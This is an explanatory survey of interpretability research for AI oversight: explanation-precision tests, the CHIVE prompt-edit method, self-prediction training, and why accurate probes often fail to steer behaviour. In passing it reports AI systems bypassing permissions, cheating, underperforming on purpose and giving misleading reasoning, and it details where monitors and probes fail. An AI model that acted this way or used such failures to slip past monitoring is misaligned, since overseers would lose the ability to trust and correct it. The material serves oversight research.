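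In their procedure, a language model writes questions related to the original one. A person then reads the explanation and infers how the model will answer, skipping questions on which the explanation has no bearing. The precision of the explanation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = M(x')\big]$$

where $C^*$ contains the remaining questions, $h(x')$ is the person's inference and $M(x')$ is the model's answer. A separate score, generality, measures how varied these questions are.

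GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no factual questions. In one failure, it answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered "no". Human ratings of the explanations' plausibility had almost no correlation with their precision (0.01), so training models to please readers may not make their explanations more useful.

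A precision of 80% may not mean much if readers could have predicted most of the answers anyway. Later work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore has the predictor guess once without the explanation and once with it. The improvement is the explanation's uplift. The same test works for a transparency tool if its output replaces the explanation.

### Planted hints

The easiest way to know what influenced a model is to add the influence yourself. In a hint experiment, researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and run the model with and without it. If the answer changes, the cue influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Otherwise, the explanation should not attribute the answer to the cue.

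*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used cues of this kind to train models. Its six training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 35% of multiple-choice questions. The training rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the answer on the altered input. On cues, this raised the second model's score by 35 points, on a measure that combines the share of cue-driven answers it identifies and the share of other answers it correctly leaves unflagged. When the altered inputs were instead related questions, such as one asking for the least of something rather than the most, the second model's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The two measures differ, so these gains are only roughly comparable. The gains on cues also failed to carry over to cues that argue against an answer, even though this changes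 the task very little.

Hint experiments are narrow because the researchers know in advance both the possible cause and the behaviour it might affect, while someone investigating a strange reply knows only the behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that the test becomes less informative as models improve, because when a model ignores hints, researchers have no influence to look for in its explanations.

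### How CHIVE finds causes

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which Karvonen and colleagues released in August 2026, looks for causes that nobody planted. For the tool evaluation, it works as follows:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. Behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the responses go on to the next step. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
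3. **Investigate.** Opus edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Another model answers the fixed question for each of them, which gives the new rate of the behaviour. Opus usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments, including some that could refute its favourite hypothesis.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. CHIVE keeps investigations with an average score of at least 8 over five judgements.

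The model calls for one investigation cost about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the target.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggest instead of following the arithmetic. Other experiments support this explanation. The names `upper` and `lower` produced the error 57% of the time, and `range` and `offset` produced it 20% of the time.

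Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they draw up to four claims, each stating that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard everything in between.

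Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that experiment provides a true claim. Removing the rest of the animation script changed it by only about 7 points and would provide a false one. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate by about 43 points, so that experiment could not be used for either kind of claim. The false claims are plausible because Opus had selected each of these edits as worth testing.

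The gap between the thresholds guards against sampling noise. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the measured change can be as large as

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30} + \frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 points. With a single cut-off at 30 points, many edits near it would get the wrong label by chance. The drawback is that the test leaves out edits with middling effects, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

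For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers then removed claims that had vague mechanisms, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results that did not replicate. They also balanced the number of true and false claims, which left 1,294.

### Three tools and no uplift

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the tool conditions, it can make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. For each call to an autoencoder, it chooses up to 32 tokens. The natural-language autoencoder returns a description of each token, and the sparse autoencoder returns a list of 15 features for each. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in auditing games. The table shows the AUROC on the 1,294 claims for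 Opus and two other predictors.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. Across these settings, the tools changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. This test could easily miss a gain of half a point, but it would probably have detected one large enough to matter to an investigator.

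To make the tools work, they rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise prompts and settings overnight. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so that it could not pick the wrong tokens. None of this helped, and the tools did no better on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of 4,433 claims.

The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, although the transcript alone then gave an AUROC of 0.87. The reasoning did not always reveal the cause of the model's choices. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, the model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show came last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. An overseer would want a tool to help in cases like this, where the written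 reasoning can mislead a reader about the cause.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but did not describe how the two were connected. The predictor could already see both in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge look for causal statements in the NLA descriptions for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Only 3 of these claims (0.6%) had a description stating that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Reading the descriptions of every token raised the figure to only 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens was not the reason.

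The judge found at least one weaker supporting clue for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the prediction made from the transcript improved its AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the predictor had already inferred.

The tools did change the predictor's answers, mainly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Two examples from earlier runs show how the same inference can succeed or fail. In the first, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although that model can't generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. No NLA description mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor concluded, correctly, that the reminder would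 change nothing. In the second, Gemma wrote about an actor's secret charity work under the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". The description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor concluded that the word didn't matter, but replacing it with "Fans" removed the charity theme.

In auditing games, an investigator can look for concepts that appear in the activations but not in the prompt, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave such traces. That strategy fails here because the prompt contains the cause, along with many things that aren't the cause. The logit lens and SAEs failed on *Pando* in much the same way, showing which fields were present rather than which ones the model used. The activations may not contain the causal link, in which case finding it would require examining the model's weights or circuits. Or they may contain it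 in a form these tools don't extract. The results are consistent with both explanations.

The result is relevant to how developers use such tools in system cards. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which the tool has not tested. They recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive and reporting separately what a reader of the transcript would have concluded. They do not dismiss the tools, because their test is only a proxy for these harder questions and involves simpler behaviours. A model writing code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly than a model misreading two parameter names.

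### Finding a hypothesis and choosing between hypotheses

Noisy tools are less useful for suggesting hypotheses if a model can guess the causes without them, as Claude Opus did for the four published NLA cases. For each case, Karvonen and colleagues asked Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 ten times each for five possible causes of the behaviour. Both models were trained before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the cases. The published cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts for six of the eight pairings of model and case, and in at least six attempts for the other two. Opus 4.5 did worst on the case where English prompts got Russian replies, and its first guess was the faulty training data in only three attempts.

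Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to come up with roughly the right cause of an unexpected behaviour, though they have not tested this estimate. If they are right, the harder task is choosing between the guesses. When editing the prompt can show which guess is right, this is still not much of an obstacle, because testing a hundred guesses might cost on the order of ten dollars at CHIVE's prices. The difficulty comes when no clean edit exists, and the CHIVE results give little reason to trust current tools to choose in those cases.

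Transparency tools could still be useful for suggesting hypotheses when nobody has noticed anything odd yet. An investigator might scan thousands of transcripts for unusual readouts, or look for an unknown quirk in a fine-tuned model. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that methods that take fewer resources work well for explaining a single known incident. It studied models that had cheated, underperformed on purpose or reported wrongdoing without being told to. It found that reading the chain of thought was a key first step for forming hypotheses, and that editing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to verify them.

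### Training models to predict themselves

The same experiments can teach a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After one of its own replies, the model reads a claim about an edit and answers "yes" or "no". For the larger model, CHIVE used Qwen itself as the investigator, so a more capable teacher could not explain any improvement.

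Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims from simulated safety tests unlike the training conversations, and also improved on hint experiments, which were absent from the training data. Their AUROC on the new claims was within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts without special training. An overseer with access to Opus would therefore have gained little by asking either trained model.

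A good ranking did not always come with good answers. When a user's opinion had changed the large model's moral verdict, the trained model reported this in only 11% of cases, though it gave no false positives. To detect the influence reliably, an overseer would have to use the trained model's output probabilities rather than its answers.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The large model's accuracy at crediting hints only when they had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, but the small model did not improve. On CHIVE claims, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they described specific experiments very confidently and were often wrong.

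### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Privileged access is information about a model's own workings that the model can use and an outside observer can't. Without it, a model's self-report draws only on what an observer could also read in the transcript, and the model may have an incentive to misreport. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, which trains two models on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it probably has information that wasn't in the training data.

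Binder and colleagues asked questions such as what the second character of the model's answer would be. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model and had trained on the same facts about Llama. The method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same study found no advantage for self-prediction in hint experiments.

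They found none for CHIVE claims either. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on about 24,000 claims about itself and, in a separate run, on as many claims about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Other results conflict with this. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. But some of this advantage comes from the explaining model sharing a coordinate system with the target. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, which rose to 74 after the researchers trained a map from the 8B model's activations to its own. The closely related Llama 3 8B did as well as the target. Li and colleagues also found an advantage in hint experiments, using the same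 pair of models as Karvonen's team. The objection about coordinate systems does not apply there, because the explaining model reads only text.

Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy. The effect may be fragile, or private information may help only after a model has learned its general habits from the data, which would take many more examples for varied behaviours than for hints.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints and similar cues had influenced an earlier version of itself, with a penalty to keep its behaviour close to that version's. Its behaviour still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although all its training labels described the old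 behaviour. Changing activations at a given point also tended to shift the answer and the explanation together (a correlation of 0.89), so the model seems to use some of the same computation for both. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can infer their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', so Barez and colleagues count this line of work as evidence against privileged access.

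*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reports the largest advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, and trained it to answer questions about what the assistant had done or would do. On new tests that included flattery, lying under pressure and reward hacking, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data.

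That gap probably overstates the benefit of privileged access. Another outside model, which had no such training and read only the transcripts, scored 0.828, so something besides lack of access must have held back the two trained outsiders. That model is the fairer comparison, and the observer still beats it by about 8 points, a substantial lead. Only a later stage of training used CHIVE-style questions, along with multiple-choice ones, to teach the observer to reason before answering. This raised its score in that mode from 0.719 to 0.823, which only matched an outside monitor. The study didn't test models trained to conceal a goal, so it doesn't show that an observer would expose one.

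### When self-explanations help

Ordinary self-explanations, without special training, can also help an observer. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. A predictor saw one case with the model's answer, then had to predict its answer on a similar case that differed in at most two features. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

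$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and all 18 models' explanations helped on average.

Most of that gain did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain shrank by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 models, it fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. The drop is consistent across families, which is some evidence of privileged access, but explanations from an outside model could provide roughly nine tenths of the gain.

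The averages also don't show how often explanations failed badly. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

Some errors come from randomness rather than from bad explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging an explanation by a single run, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would give a gain of only 78%. They measured a gain of 36%, which left plenty of room for better explanations.

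These findings seem to conflict with CHIVE, where untrained models' explanations did not improve predictions, but the tasks differ greatly. A patient's profile lists a few features, and an explanation that names the important ones nearly answers the question, much as true explanations did on *Pando*. A CHIVE transcript may contain dozens of possible causes, and the behaviour is often a mistake that the model has not detected. The predictors also differed in strength. Mayne's team did not use the most capable models available, which might have predicted better without explanations and gained less from them.

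### What prompt edits can and cannot reveal

Karvonen and colleagues left out steering and activation patching because their test did not allow tools to intervene on the model. They also tested no gradient methods, the only white-box tools that clearly helped on *Pando*. Gradient methods would be the most interesting tools to try next, although they are a borderline case under this rule because they estimate the effect of a change without making it.

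Nobody knows how high a score is possible. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict without making them, in which case an AUROC of 0.81 might already be close to the limit. The tools, the self-trained models and the models trained on each other all scored close to Opus reading the transcript, which weakly suggests such a limit. But on the unfiltered claims, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus, so at least there the transcript contained more information than Opus had extracted.

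The test also covers only causes that an edit can isolate, and even a simple edit may change more than intended. Renaming two parameters is about as clean as an edit can be, but other causes are harder to isolate. For example, to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested, an investigator would have to remove the suspicion and change nothing else. Making the scenario more realistic might remove the suspicion, but it could also make the stakes seem higher or the harm more vivid, and the model might respond to those changes instead.

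## Why a tool that detects a behaviour may fail to control it

When no edit to the prompt can isolate a suspected cause, an investigator can try changing the activations instead. For example, if a probe detects from the activations that a model is about to make something up, the investigator can add or subtract the probe's direction to try to change how often the model does so. This steering often has little effect, even when the probe is almost perfectly accurate. A probe learns whichever direction best separates its training examples, and the model's later layers may not use that direction.

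### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Later layers read $a$, and a high value makes the model lie. The second number, $b$, carries the same information with less noise, but no later layer reads it. The average activation is $(1, 1)$ for lies and $(-1, -1)$ for honest answers. Around these averages, $a$ has a variance of 1 and $b$ a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently.

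The best linear detector, known as Fisher's discriminant, gives more weight to the less noisy number. It multiplies the difference between the averages by the inverse of the noise covariance $\Sigma$:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 200 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

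Only $a$ affects the output, so the causal direction is $c = (1, 0)$. The cosine between the two is

$$\cos(w, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 100^2}} \approx 0.01$$

A push of length 2 along the detector's direction raises $a$ by only 0.02, which is 1% of the distance between the two averages. The model therefore lies about as often as before. But the same push raises $b$ by almost 2, enough for the detector to classify an honest answer as a lie. An overseer who used the detector to check whether the steering had worked would wrongly conclude that it had. Pushing harder doesn't solve the problem, because raising $a$ by 2 would take a push of length 200 and move $b$ by 2,000 standard deviations. In a real network, where few directions are completely unused, a push that large would probably wreck the output.

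The table compares three directions, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Change in $a$ per unit of push |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector, (1, 100) | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| Difference of averages, (1, 1) | 0.998 | 0.71 |
| Causal direction, (1, 0) | 0.921 | 1.00 |

The difference of averages, the usual way to compute a steering vector, is a good compromise here, but it can also fail. If the averages were $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, -10)$, their difference would point along $(1, 10)$, and its cosine with the causal direction would be only 0.1.

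### The same gap in real networks

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) showed that a linear model's weights have to filter out whatever interferes with the signal, so they generally don't point along the signal. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) therefore looked for the pattern that best explains the activations, given the label. For yes-or-no labels, this pattern is the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

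Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

A small $\lambda$ gives something close to Fisher's discriminant, and a very large one gives the difference of averages. In the two-number example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance, 0.505, raises the cosine with the causal direction from 0.01 to 0.32.

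The experiments used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that none could steer better just by being applied more strongly. The best detectors had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, steering along the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them steered better still. The advantage of these intermediate directions shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched. The gap between detection and steering in these experiments is consistent but much smaller than in the example,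 where the detector has almost no effect.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain what a direction needs in order to have an effect. For a concept such as refusal, they list tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't", and measure their total probability. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other, $p$ the next-token distribution, and $J$ the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. A small push $v$ then changes the total probability by approximately

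$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation across tokens, weighted by their probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the push affects the output at all. In the example, $b$ has none. Responsiveness, the second, is low when the concept's words have almost no probability in this context or already have nearly all of it. The last factor is alignment, which measures whether the push favours these words over others.

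Because the three factors (capacity, responsiveness and alignment) multiply, a low value for any one of them can ruin the effect. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was also scarce. At a typical point in the text, the output was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total, and these changed with the context, so a vector that works on one prompt can fail on another.

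Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. These "causal probes" steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model, and detected concepts only 3% less accurately. Much of the gap between detection and steering therefore comes from training probes only to detect.

Whether steering works also depends on the concept and the layer. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering works when a concept aligns with the model's output step. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering between continents changed the probability of the intended answer by 0.77, while steering concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that probe accuracy in one Qwen model peaked at layer 27, but steering worked best at layer 20. In a model from another family, the best layer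 for steering came after the best layer for probing.

### Accurate detectors with little or no effect

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, for example "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 on, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. They also built a refusal direction from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine with the difference between average activations on invented and real cases was −0.06, little more than expected by chance. Adding this difference to the activations, which is the usual way to steer a model, made refusals rarer instead of more common.

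They built a second detection direction from the output weights of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They interpret this as a small but real alignment. But the two directions are built partly from the same words. "I" and "The" appear on the same side of both, and "It" appears on opposite sides. If different words had unrelated output weights of equal size, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

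Steering along the second direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The researchers then rotated it by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on harder questions. Compared with no steering, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with only one wrong refusal in 55 questions about real things. This test did not include the unrotated direction. In a smaller trial that did, the model refused 17 of 20 questions with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one, so the rotation itself may have added very little.

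Galeone and colleagues also warn against using the cosine to predict whether steering will work. Gemma normally wraps data in code-block markers, and a single direction both detected this habit and removed it in every test. But the cosine between the controlling direction and a detector for the habit built from activations was close to chance, as it was for invented places. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is hard to steer, and the only way to find out is to try steering it.

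Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They computed a direction in each model's activations that separated right answers from wrong ones, and added it at one layer just before the answer began, at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

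However, steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, and the two smallest models had answered fewer than one question in seven correctly. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. For the five larger models, the probability a model gave its own answer was a better detector. It is also a little suspicious that steering corrected exactly zero answers, because even steering in a random direction should correct a few that were nearly right. The steering may have hardly changed the answers, or garbled them.

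Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined when a direction that reveals a model's answer can also be used to steer it. The study tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at eight points during training. On four kinds of simple task, probes for the correct answer had AUROCs of at least 0.990 at all eight points. Xun then pushed the activations along each probe's direction and measured the change in the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, the push had no more effect than random pushes. The push helped in one combination and did harm in four, all within the first 2,000 training steps.

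Chance alone would produce about two such exceptions in 48 tests, so the one success means little. The harmful cases are harder to dismiss because they cluster early. During training, activations along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold while the effect of a push stayed tiny, as one would expect if training kept strengthening a copy that the output doesn't use. But at the earliest point, the largest models' own answers were barely better than guessing, so a probe that was already almost perfect was probably reading a simple property of the prompt.

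Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, report that better probes do have more causal effect. They studied how often a model abandons a correct trivia answer when the user objects. For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they computed the difference in activations between the two cases, then averaged these differences over questions to get a direction. In three models, they removed this direction at every layer and repeated the test.

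| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in answers abandoned for a wrong one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the most accurate direction had a clear effect, cutting the rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. But three models are too few to establish a relationship between accuracy and effect, and the interval for the smallest model is wide enough to include the same effect. Xun's far more accurate probes also had almost no effect. Accuracy may be more informative when the comparison is hard. A probe that distinguishes giving in from holding firm on the same question can't succeed by recognising difficult questions. An almost perfect probe on an easy contrast may instead rely on any of several cues that the model doesn't use.

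### Cases where detection led to control

In some experiments, the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it quite well. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) studied whether a model will set aside its task to help someone in distress. For three small models, Cadile computed the difference between average activations on empathetic and task-focused texts. At each model's best layer, this direction separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on new examples.

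Steering gave very different degrees of control in three models with nearly identical detection scores. In Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, steering towards empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time, but steering away from it produced empty or repetitive output. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-mini stayed coherent when steered either way, but steering succeeded only 65.3% and 61.7% of the time. Cadile also suspects that the direction measures a lack of focus on the task rather than empathy. Steering could then have worked because a model less focused on collecting coins may well stop to help someone.

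Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, used probes to control behaviour without modifying activations. They cut off a reasoning model's output after each sentence, sampled ten continuations, and recorded how often these led to a behaviour such as sycophancy. They then trained linear probes to predict that frequency from the activations at the end of the sentence. Across four models and six behaviours, these probes were 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained only on final answers did much worse early in the reasoning. The researchers conclude that models represent behaviour they are heading towards differently from behaviour they have already shown, though the final-answer probes may have done worse partly because they were tested on an unfamiliar kind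 of text.

One way to steer a model is to have it write several versions of its next sentence, score each with a probe, and keep the one most likely to lead to the wanted behaviour. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model preferred a small immediate reward to a larger later one 46% of the time. Selecting against this behaviour lowered the rate to 5%, and selecting for it raised the rate to 89%, without any malformed answers. On gpt-oss-20b, ordinary steering ruined almost all outputs for three of the six behaviours tested, while selection still worked. For the other three, ordinary steering had a stronger effect. Selection also takes more computation, because the model has to write every sentence several times.

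The two-number example shows why selection can succeed where pushing fails. If some candidate sentences lead towards a lie and others don't, $a$ and $b$ vary together across the candidates, so the candidate with the lowest $b$ usually has a low $a$ too. Pushing directly on $b$ breaks this correlation. Selection only works if the candidates differ in the relevant way, so it can't help with a prompt on which the model always behaves the same.

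### Steering without identifying what the model represents

Conversely, steering can work without revealing how the model represents a concept. In the two-number example, adding $(1, 2)$ or $(1, -2)$ changes $a$, and therefore the output, by the same amount, even though the two vectors have a cosine of −0.6. Nobody could tell from the model's behaviour which of them, if either, is "the lying direction".

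Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For a small push, the change in the logits is $Jv$, with $J$ the same kind of matrix as before. If a vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Whenever such a $v_0$ exists, infinitely many vectors steer equally well. The matrix $J$ depends on the prompt, however, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. More varied prompts could therefore rule out some of the alternatives.

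Experiments on two models and five traits, such as politeness, found that adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector hardly changed the measured trait. The experiments also compared two steering vectors for each trait, built with different methods. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects. This fits the theory that different vectors can have equivalent effects, but the vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect. To rule that out, each vector would have to outperform no steering by a clear margin.

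What a steered model writes about itself should also be treated with caution. In *AuditBench*, target models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have. A vector that produces confessions may simply make the words of a confession more likely.

### What evidence each causal claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy to show what different experiments can establish. The levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence at one level does not justify claims at a higher one. The table applies the hierarchy to their example, refusal.

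| Level | Question | Suitable evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe predicts refusals on new prompts | Whether the model uses these activations to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Steering or removing a direction changes the refusal rate more than random changes do | Whether this is the main mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompt |
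| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this harmful request if they had been different? | The same prompt, rerun with only that change, produces a refusal | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Galeone and colleagues' perfect AUROC for invented places is evidence of an association. Aamir and Bin Adil intervened on Qwen 7B by removing a direction, and measured an average effect: a 4.8-point drop in the share of answers that flipped. That average doesn't identify which answers the direction caused. Removing the direction might have prevented about 5% of answers from flipping and caused no new flips, or it might have prevented 10% and caused 5%.

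Overseers often want to make a counterfactual claim, such as "the model would have told the truth if it had not believed it was unobserved". A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same random draws and change a single activation, which is impossible with a patient in a clinical trial. This shows what that change does, but not whether it removed the belief and nothing else. By the null-space argument, a successful change in behaviour can't show that either. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, meaning examples in which the concept is known to vary while other things stay fixed.

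### Uses for a detector without a lever

An overseer can act on a detector's alarm without changing the model's activations, for example by pausing an agent, withholding an answer or asking a person to review it. These responses can work even if the direction the detector reads doesn't cause anything. Xun likewise distinguishes sensors from levers, arguing that high probe accuracy supports monitoring a model but not controlling it by steering.

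The unused copy may even be better for monitoring. In the two-number example, a detector that reads only $a$ catches about 37% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one that relies mainly on $b$ catches nearly all.

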